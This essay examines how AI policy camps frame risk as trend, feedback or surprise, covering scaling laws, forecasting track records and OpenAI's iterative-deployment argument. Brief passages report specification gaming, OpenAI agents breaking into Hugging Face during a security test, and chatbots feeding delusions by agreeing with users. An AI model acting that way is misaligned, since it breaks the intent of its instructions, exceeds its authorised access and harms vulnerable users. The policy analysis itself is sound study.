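# How AI policy camps choose between predictable and surprising accounts of AI risk

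## Three descriptions of AI risk and the policies they are used to support

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, company rules and international agreements that govern how people build and use AI systems. Much of it deals with harms that have not happened yet or have happened only on a small scale, such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids, new biological weapons, mass unemployment, and systems that their operators can no longer control. Anyone who proposes a policy for such harms has to judge how far they can be foreseen. That judgment usually comes with a framing, a way of describing the risk that makes some policies look natural and others unreasonable. Three framings recur in the debate.

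The trend framing is the claim that AI's progress or harms follow a curve regular enough to extrapolate. Bacteria with unlimited food are the textbook case outside AI. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) describes how one bacterium becomes 2, then 4, then 8, doubling every few hours. Someone who counts them at noon and again at six can estimate how many there will be at midnight.

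In the feedback framing, a known self-reinforcing process could produce a sudden extreme outcome. In a stock market bubble, for example, rising prices attract buyers, whose purchases push prices up further, until a small disturbance can end the rise. For AI, people usually have in mind recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with less and less human work. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1966.

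The surprise framing is the claim that nobody can forecast the most important outcomes in time to prepare for them specifically. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 did so much damage partly because people did not expect it. If they had expected it, fewer people would have lived on the exposed coasts, and governments would have set up a warning system.

### Black swans and dragon kings

The tsunami example comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes on probability. The surprise framing also takes its best-known term, "black swan", from him. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, Taleb gives three criteria for a black swan. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people invent explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the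 outbreak of war in 1914, the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the spread of the internet.

Taleb argues that whether an event meets the criteria for a black swan depends on the observer, since the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the people who planned them. An AI accident could likewise surprise legislators even if engineers at the company involved had worried about it for months. So a claim that "nobody could have foreseen this" needs checking against what particular people knew.

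The physicist Didier Sornette, who studies earthquakes and financial crashes, introduced the idea of the dragon king in opposition to the black swan. The two ideas rest on different interpretations of a statistical pattern. The sizes of earthquakes, forest fires and many other events follow a power law, in which small events are common, large ones are rare, and no break separates the two. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) describes the usual inference from this pattern, which is that a great earthquake starts as a small one and keeps growing. On this view, it differs from small earthquakes only in size, so nothing distinguishes it in advance.

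A dragon king is an extreme event produced by a different mechanism from smaller events, so it does not belong to the same statistical population. Paris, for example, is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. Sornette attributes this to centuries of centralised government that kept adding to the capital's importance. He also reports that a single distribution describes about 99% of the runs of losses in the Nasdaq index over twenty years, and that the few exceptions include the crashes of 1987 and 2000. A one-day fall of 10% happens about once in four years, so if daily losses were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years. Markets have suffered many crashes of that size within decades, because one day's fall in a crash helps to cause the next.

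Sornette argues that dragon-kings can be predicted because the separate mechanism that produces them may leave traces as it builds up. His strongest example is the carbon-composite pressure tank carried on rockets. As the load on a tank rises, tiny cracks give off sound. Existing damage makes further damage more likely, so the noise accelerates, and engineers can use the acceleration to estimate when the tank will burst. By 2009 the European aerospace industry routinely used this method. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) lists warning signs that should apply more widely, including slower recovery from small disturbances, larger fluctuations, and parts of a system starting to move in step.

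It is less clear how far this applies beyond tanks. Sornette's method for markets predicts the end of a bubble, which may be a plateau or a slow decline instead of a crash. Sornette and Ouillon concede that data are scarce and that some dragon kings may arrive at random times, in which case forecasters can give only long-run odds. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) compares prediction to medical diagnosis, because the signs show that a shift is approaching but not exactly when it will happen. Engineers can learn what the noise means by bursting many tanks, but nobody has calibrated the warning signs for a runaway self-improving AI system because nobody can rehearse the first one.

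Sornette and Ouillon also object to the black swan view on moral grounds. They say it promotes "an attitude of irresponsibility", since no one can be held responsible for a catastrophe that was a pure surprise. This may well be true of some bankers and software companies, but a belief's bad effects are no reason to think it false. Rejecting black swans on this ground alone would be motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it.

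### Telling a trend from a feedback process

The difference between a trend and a feedback process has a simple mathematical form. Let x be whatever is growing: a population, a price, or some measure of what AI systems can do. In exponential growth, x grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = kx

Here k is a constant. The percentage growth rate never changes, and x takes as long to double when it is large as when it was small. In a stronger feedback process, growth in x also raises the percentage rate:

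dx/dt = kx^m, with m above 1

Suppose x starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. The exponential solution is x = e^(0.5t), which keeps doubling about every 1.4 years. With m = 2, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.5t), which becomes infinite at year 2, when the denominator reaches zero. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three months), so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

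| Years from start | Exponential growth (m = 1) | Faster than exponential (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 1.8 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 1.9 | 2.59 | 20.00 |

At six months the curves differ by about 4%, but the difference is harder to see in practice because observers have to estimate k from the same data. An exponential curve with k = 0.575 also passes through 1.33 at six months, and at three months it differs from the m = 2 curve by only about 1%. Two people can therefore fit different equations to the same early measurements and disagree in good faith about whether a runaway is coming.

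Any m above 1 produces a blow-up 1/(k(m − 1)) years from this starting point, which is year 4 for m = 1.5 and year 20 for m = 1.1. If m is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and never blows up. Much of the argument about RSI is in effect about the value of m, because it concerns whether better AI systems speed up the next round of improvement more than proportionally or whether each round gets harder and uses up the gain.

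World population data show the same difficulty. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population had grown faster than exponentially for most of known history. They derived the blow-up from a feedback in which more people develop more technology, which lets the Earth support more people. The date of the blow-up was hard to fix because many different curves fitted almost equally well. Curves with blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the recent acceleration. A fit that left the date free gave 2078, and a more elaborate formula gave 2052, plus or minus ten years. Johansen and Sornette interpreted the blow-up as a sign that the present regime must give way to another, not as a forecast of infinite population.

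In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made an older forecast of this type. They fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that it went to infinity at about November 13, 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. According to Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months by the end of 2025.

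The formula matched world population until the 1990s and then failed. The failure was visible earlier in the growth rate. The formula requires that rate to keep rising, but by Johansen and Sornette's figures it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970. Von Foerster and his colleagues also wanted some mechanism to hold the population steady, which at the time meant roughly halving the birth rate. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the literal forecast and used the equation to attract attention.

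Sometimes both descriptions fit the same data. Hong Kong's Hang Seng share index grew by an average of 13.8% a year over thirty years, which looks like a steady trend. Sornette points out that the index rarely followed that trend. It repeatedly accelerated and crashed, and eight of its peaks came just before a fall of more than 15% within three weeks. A pension fund with a thirty-year horizon could reasonably rely on the trend, but someone investing borrowed money for a year would need to consider the feedback.

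*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes tests for deciding which regime AI is in. One is whether simple scaling models, which predict an AI system's performance from the resources that go into it, keep working. Another is whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. The growth example suggests giving the self-improvement test more weight. An exponential forecast would pass the scaling test for months on the way to a blow-up, whereas evidence about self-improvement bears directly on the mechanism behind the blow-up.

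### From a description to a policy

Knowing how far we can foresee the danger from AI would not by itself settle what we should do about it. An argument from predictability to policy also needs a bridge premise, an assumption that connects the two, which its author often leaves unstated.

Taleb has drawn different policies from the premise that rare events are unpredictable, depending on the kind of harm at stake. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, he concludes that inventors and entrepreneurs should plan less and tinker as much as possible, because they usually have little to lose and a great deal to gain from a rare event. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, also start from events that no one can foresee, but they call for severe limits on genetically modified organisms. An investor who backs a bad idea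 loses only the stake, whereas Taleb and colleagues argue that a modified organism could do irreversible damage that spreads through connected ecosystems.

People who agree that AI will surprise us disagree about the reversibility premise, the claim that AI errors can be undone. If errors will be local and recoverable, like a faulty product that a company can withdraw, then surprise is a reason to experiment freely and learn. If a single error could be worldwide and permanent, the same expectation of surprise supports a halt. Which of these describes AI depends on how AI systems are connected and how far people can correct them, so the claim that the future is unknowable does not settle the question.

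The feedback framing needs a premise about whether warning signs come early enough for anyone to act on them. In the worked example, six months before the blow-up, x is only 4, and it reaches 10 with about ten weeks left. An agency that takes six months to respond would have to act while x still looked small. Sornette, who believes that the signs usually exist, favours watching for them and steering. He compares a well-run institution to a motorcyclist who reads the road, and says that if he ever has to rely on his helmet, the essential has already failed. Taleb trusts robustness to errors more than better predictions. The nearest equivalent in AI policy is resilience, which means limiting and repairing harm whatever its source instead of predicting and preventing each harm. The case for resilience assumes that general defences will work against a danger nobody has specified.

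Arguments that use the trend framing usually reach a policy by adding a premise about whether laws and institutions can adapt quickly enough, since even a perfectly regular trend may be too fast for them.

| Framing | Bridge premise | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Institutions can adapt as fast as the curve rises | Ordinary regulation, revised as harms appear |
| Trend | The curve will reach dangerous levels before safeguards are ready | Slower development |
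| Feedback | Warning signs leave time to act | Monitoring, with responses agreed in advance |
| Feedback | Warning signs come too late or not at all | A halt before the process starts |
| Surprise | Errors are local and recoverable | Free experimentation |
| Surprise | Errors are worldwide and irreversible | A halt until developers show that their systems are safe |
| Surprise | General defences work against unspecified harms | Resilience |

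Five camps make most of these arguments. Developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they have to defend both the decision to build and the safeguards they choose. The "AI as normal technology" school expects AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and prefers building resilience over imposing drastic restrictions. Pause advocates want governments to stop the development of the most powerful systems, at least for a time. Opponents of regulation argue that rules written for speculative harms will do more harm than they prevent. Regulators are the legislators and officials who write and enforce the rules, and they have to act while the other camps still disagree.

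Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three groups in a similar way, using one manifesto-like text from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, called for international action to halt or strictly control development. The investor Marc Andreessen presented faster technological growth as the cure for almost every problem and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms to marginalised communities, defended the right to refuse harmful systems altogether. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that presenting a future as inevitable narrows the range of policies people consider. One text per group is enough to show how such an argument works, but it gives little evidence of how far the group's members agree.

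The camps overlap, and one person may use several framings. Makrehchi describes AI as predictable in its median effects but open to extreme outcomes in the tail. These claims are consistent because predicting the typical effect is different from predicting the worst case. He recommends standards and audits for everyday uses, and capability thresholds and kill switches for extreme ones. A company may build advanced AI and also ask for limits on it. People and organisations also change their minds. OpenAI once expected very capable AI to arrive suddenly, and later came to expect gradual progress.

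## What has been predictable about AI and what has not

How predictable AI has been depends on what forecasters were trying to predict. They have done very well on training loss, which measures how badly an AI system predicts the data it learns from. They have done unevenly on specific capabilities, such as adding numbers or finding flaws in software, and badly on AI's effects on society. Very few forecasts of model behaviour, meaning what a system does with its capabilities once people use it, have been precise enough to score.

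### Training loss

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −ln p, and the training loss is the average of these losses over many words. A model that typically gives the right word a 1-in-8 chance has a loss of about 2.08.

A scaling law relates the loss to the resources that go into training. In its simplest form,

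L = aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation (usually called "compute"), and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 0.89, whether the starting point is a small model or a large one, and the 1-in-8 model improves to about 1 in 6.4. On a graph with logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, which developers can extend to a model they have not built yet.

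In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, an Anthropic paper, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported that such lines fitted dozens of measurements across several orders of magnitude, with only tiny deviations. They compared compute, data and model size to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because a shortage of one limits the gain from adding the others. They also thought the regularity explained much of the industry's growth, because paying for a very large model is less risky when a company can calculate what a given loss will cost.

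A scaling law predicts a model's loss for a given amount of compute, but not how much compute anyone will buy. The loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Within those limits, the method has held up. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, count scaling laws and compute trends among the inputs that carry a genuine predictive signal. But hardly anyone outside a laboratory cares about the loss for its own sake, and a legislator cannot infer from a fall from 2.08 to 1.85 whether the model can help someone write a computer virus.

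### Specific capabilities

Ganguli and colleagues' main claim was that loss falls smoothly as models grow, while some skills appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

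They explained the combination by comparing it to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day. One task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. The unevenness has persisted in much stronger systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on an index that combines many tests, and the highest in mathematics. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

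*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that such jumps might be an artefact of the scoring. Suppose a test question has a ten-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
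|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit can improve steadily for years while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who had tracked accuracy per digit would have expected the score to rise.

Later work found that this explains some jumps but not others. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice exams. They used accuracy and continuous measures, including the probability the model gave the correct answer. On every measure, performance rose sharply only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to predict when a model will reach a given loss, but has to find out by experiment which skills appear at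 that loss.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers used to start a training run. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even when measured on a continuous scale. If large models behave the same way, even a perfect theory of scaling would give only the odds that a particular run produces a particular skill.

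Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found few jumps in a large collection of tests, but they required the total gain to be 100 times the median step from one model size to the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this threshold excludes large jumps. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the ratio is only 8.5 and the leap from 20% to 90% does not qualify. By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had reported sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal workings, though researchers still could not say which changes in performance reflect a real change in mechanism.

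A sudden jump in a model's measured ability can matter for policy even if it comes entirely from the scoring method. A cyberattack that needs ten correct steps fails if one is wrong, so an all-or-nothing score may reflect the danger better than a smoother measure. A smoother measure helps a regulator only if somebody has found it and monitored it before the jump. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cautions that such measures are hard to devise for complex tasks, and its explainer *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* says that earlier attempts to predict capabilities before scaling up had "decidedly mixed results".

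### How forecasts of capabilities have scored

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Their median forecast for MATH, a set of competition problems, was about 13% in June 2022, and the best system scored about 50%. Progress also beat the forecast on MMLU, and fell short only on a test of whether systems can resist doctored images. Steinhardt (2023) scored the second year in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result fell within Hypermind's range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Steinhardt judged that one miss out of two was too many, especially after both forecasts had missed the year before.

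Forecasters did better in 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the median answers to a survey with the results at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, where they were 20 points too low. Cybench tests hacking, one of the skills that governments most want warning of.

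The improvement did not continue into 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reviews a forecast its author made in mid-January about the length of software task that AI systems would be able to complete half the time that year. It reports that the forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

The starkest case of unexpected progress is FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4. Mathematicians typically spent weeks on the research behind a single problem. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Epoch's website suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Later models reached 83% and 90.2%,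 and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. In May 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year (Manifold, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*).

Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In the worst case, a flawless model would have scored about 62% on the original set, so the rise from 38% to 83% overstates how much the models improved. In November 2025, Epoch had also given models ten times as much text to work with, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48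 private problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did no better on those than on the ones Epoch had withheld.

The prediction of decades was still wrong. But the scores alone do not show a feedback process, because any score that runs from 0% to 100% tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if the underlying ability improves at a constant pace.

The same problem recurs when a harder test replaces a worn-out one. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other systems solved none. Within weeks, OpenAI had posted an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%, and that each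 result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The two problem sets differ, so the 3% and 9% are not directly comparable. Still, anyone who took the 3% to mean that open problems would stay out of reach for years was wrong within a month.

Scenario writers attempt something harder than predicting a test score, because they describe many developments and how they fit together. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own work, found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group attributes part of the gap to its starting estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research, which it now considers too high.

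The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that by 2027 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, an outcome that depended on the choices of companies and governments as much as on the technology.

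The annual State of AI Report (2026) has the longest of these records. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the forecasts were, since obvious predictions are easy to get right. All three gradings also depend on somebody's judgment of what counts as a hit, and in two of them the forecasters graded their own work.

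### Model behaviour

A developer can know a model's loss and test scores and still not know what it will do in use. Ganguli and colleagues explained that people can ask a language model anything, so some of its behaviour stays hidden until somebody happens to type the input that brings it out. Their example was *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found they could steer the game to any topic, which gave them access to all of GPT-3 through a product that seemed to have one narrow purpose. Ganguli and colleagues also found that language models became better at recommending products as they grew, with minimal effort and very little relevant training data.

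Researchers have predicted kinds of AI behaviour more successfully than specific instances. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but violates their intent. This kind of behaviour is familiar, and engineers can safely expect more examples. But knowing the category did not enable anyone to predict that OpenAI's agents would break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026.

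This layer has no equivalent of a scaling law, or even a long series of scored forecasts. Behaviour may look less regular than it is because nobody has yet measured the right quantity, as happened with some of the apparent jumps in capability. Until someone finds such a measure, a developer who promises that a new model will behave like the last one is extrapolating without a fitted curve to support the promise.

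### Effects on society

Kokotajlo's record is also the best test of whether someone who foresees the technology can foresee its consequences. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social impact were mostly wrong even in direction. They lead the "normal technology" school and have a stake in this judgment, because their case for resilience depends on social effects being hard to foresee. But they report that Kokotajlo conceded the point in a discussion with one of them.

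Many people had warned that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that this had not happened. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", the common name for delusions that chatbots feed by agreeing with their users. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that social effects emerge from how people and technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. The car and social media had unforeseen effects for the same reason.

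Surveys show that AI researchers' forecasts become unstable when a question involves the economy. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. Some gap makes sense, since employers take time to adopt technology, but 69 years is a long delay if machines already outperform people at every task. Any single date a policymaker quotes from such a survey also depends partly on the question's wording, which can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

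### The direction of past errors

Most of the misses on test scores were in the same direction, with AI improving faster than forecasters expected. Researchers' long-range estimates have also shifted toward faster progress. The 2047 figure was 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question a year before, although this shows only that researchers' views changed, since the forecast can't be scored yet. *AI 2027* is the main exception. It started from an expectation of very rapid progress and predicted faster progress than occurred, so the direction of the error depends partly on who is forecasting.

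Forecast errors that keep the same direction are partly predictable, because a forecaster can correct for them even if each result comes as a surprise. Suppose someone's forecasts fall short by 9, 12, 10 and 11 points in four successive years. The average shortfall is 10.5 points, and adding that to each forecast would have left no error larger than 1.5 points. If the forecasts had instead been 10 points too low, 12 too high, 11 too low and 13 too high, the average error would have been only 1 point, and correcting for it would have barely helped.

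The correction needs care. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate on, and several misses in one year may reflect a single mistake about the general pace of progress. Forecasters also learn from their errors, so correcting for past misses can make a new forecast less accurate. Adding 10 points to the 2025 median for FrontierMath, for example, would have made a nearly perfect forecast worse.

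People expected AI to cause more election manipulation and less attachment to chatbots than it has, and no single adjustment to their forecasts would fix both errors. The word "surprising" therefore fits AI's effects on society well, and it also fits the details of model behaviour for as long as nobody can forecast them.

The language of trends describes training loss almost perfectly. It also suits broad measures of capability, if forecasts include a wide margin of error and allow for capabilities arriving early. Individual skills are harder to classify as predictable or surprising, because a forecaster may have good reason to expect one soon without being able to name the year. The language of surprise can also mislead, as when an official who has underestimated AI test scores four years in a row calls a fifth underestimate unforeseeable.

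## OpenAI's change from a sudden to a gradual picture of progress

An AI company's decision about when to release its systems depends partly on whether it expects smooth progress or sudden jumps. OpenAI has publicly explained its thinking on this since 2019. It says it used to expect one sudden breakthrough and now expects gradual progress. It uses the gradual picture, a version of the trend framing, to argue that releasing AI systems makes later ones safer.

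### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a wide range of subjects. AI researchers normally published their models for anyone to download, but OpenAI released only a small version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It called withholding the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

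The February model had 124 million parameters. OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In May the company began calling this a "staged release", meaning it would release a family of models gradually and study the effects after each stage.

Outside researchers did much of the research on GPT-2. In one group of readers, 72% found its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first selected the GPT-2 samples. When OpenAI reported this in August, it added that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, or a worrying result from a research partner, could still change its plans. By November, readers had rated the credibility of the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as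 a reason to release the largest model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though one partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

### Gradual progress as a goal

In 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". So OpenAI had adopted the gradual picture at least two years before the document that became known for it.

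In the 2023 essay, however, Altman treated gradual change partly as something for OpenAI to bring about. He argued that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one because it would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place". Releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, he argued, would help make the transition gradual. He also thought developers would learn more from experience than from planning in isolation, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

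Altman expected the final stages of the transition to be fast even if the early ones were slow. He thought AI that could speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. This is the feedback framing, and he proposed safeguards to go with it. Independent auditors would examine systems before release, and public standards would determine when developers should stop a training run. The most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they used. He also thought developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. If the risks of release came to outweigh the benefits, OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans.

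### The argument of March 2025

The fullest defence of release is in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company published in March 2025. The argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world.
2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
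3. If AGI arrived in a single moment, developers could only practise for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power called for. OpenAI gives its handling of GPT-2 as an example.
4. If AGI arrives through a series of systems, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one.
5. Developers learn a great deal about a system from the way people use it in the real world.
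6. In a continuous world, therefore, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI calls the resulting policy iterative deployment. It releases successive systems to learn from each how to make the next one safe. Good evidence supports the fifth step. Players of *AI Dungeon*, for example, found abilities in GPT-3 that the game had seemed to rule out.

The fourth step depends on the premise that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Smooth progress does not guarantee this. Engineers can raise the pressure in a tank gradually, and the tank can still burst suddenly. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that nobody should expect an instant leap from useless systems to self-improving ones, but he expects changes between models that make existing precautions stop working. He supports iterative deployment for now, provided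 developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

GPT-2 was an easy case for the premise because all four versions shared a design and the largest already existed, so OpenAI's partners could study it before the public got it. A company that releases one generation of models to learn about the next has to draw lessons for a system that nobody has built and that it may train in a new way.

### Brundage's objection

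Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-wrote the 2019 announcement. He praised most of the March 2025 document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that the GPT-2 release already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He also denied that any of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

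The records from the time mostly support him. In its announcement, OpenAI gave misuse as the reason for withholding the model and did not mention AGI. For his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff and other AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI told him that the company had worried about misuse but had also wanted to set an example, because researchers would not be ready when it mattered if they did not start changing their publishing habits while it seemed like a joke. But this person expected progress to keep getting faster, which is different from expecting a single jump.

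OpenAI's version has some support too, because its staff did think of GPT-2 as practice. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that anyone who built AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. None existed, he said, so OpenAI was creating one. But people can also practise for a gradual change, so this does not show that OpenAI expected a sudden one. Brundage also makes the release sound more planned than it was, since in February 2019 OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

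OpenAI may have accepted part of the criticism. Mowshowitz quotes an apparently earlier wording, that OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current wording is "initially didn't release".

Brundage was more worried about the effect on future decisions. He thought the document set up a burden of proof in which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Under such a rule, an employee who wanted to delay a release would have to prove it was dangerous, although the company expects to learn about dangers by releasing. GPT-2 did little harm, but that does not show that the caution was a mistake, just as a year without a fire does not show that fire insurance was a waste. OpenAI could not have recalled the full model once people had downloaded it. A developer can lose control of a model quickly. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the image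 generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered access to a version on its own servers.

Clark later provided the best evidence for OpenAI's side. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay in which Clark wrote that people who forecast AI harms have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. He called it a big problem when such forecasts are used to justify present policy. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that a particular model will cause harm, and equally to distrust confident predictions that it is safe, since someone who cannot time a danger may also expect it too late.

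### How fast is "continuous"?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a different objection in a series whose pieces present their individual authors' views. According to *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, AI forecasters usually call progress continuous if it matches the trend they would have extrapolated from past data, while many other people take the word to mean slow and gradual. OpenAI does not define the word, but its conclusion that the continuous world is easier to manage makes sense mainly if continuous progress is also slow.

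OpenAI does not seem to expect slow progress. In the same document, it predicts that the world after AGI will probably be "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s", and that AGI's transformative impact will start within a few years. The MIRI piece takes this to mean centuries of change in a few years. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI predicted when the change would start, not how long it would take. But the objection only requires that a foreseeable change can still be too fast to manage.

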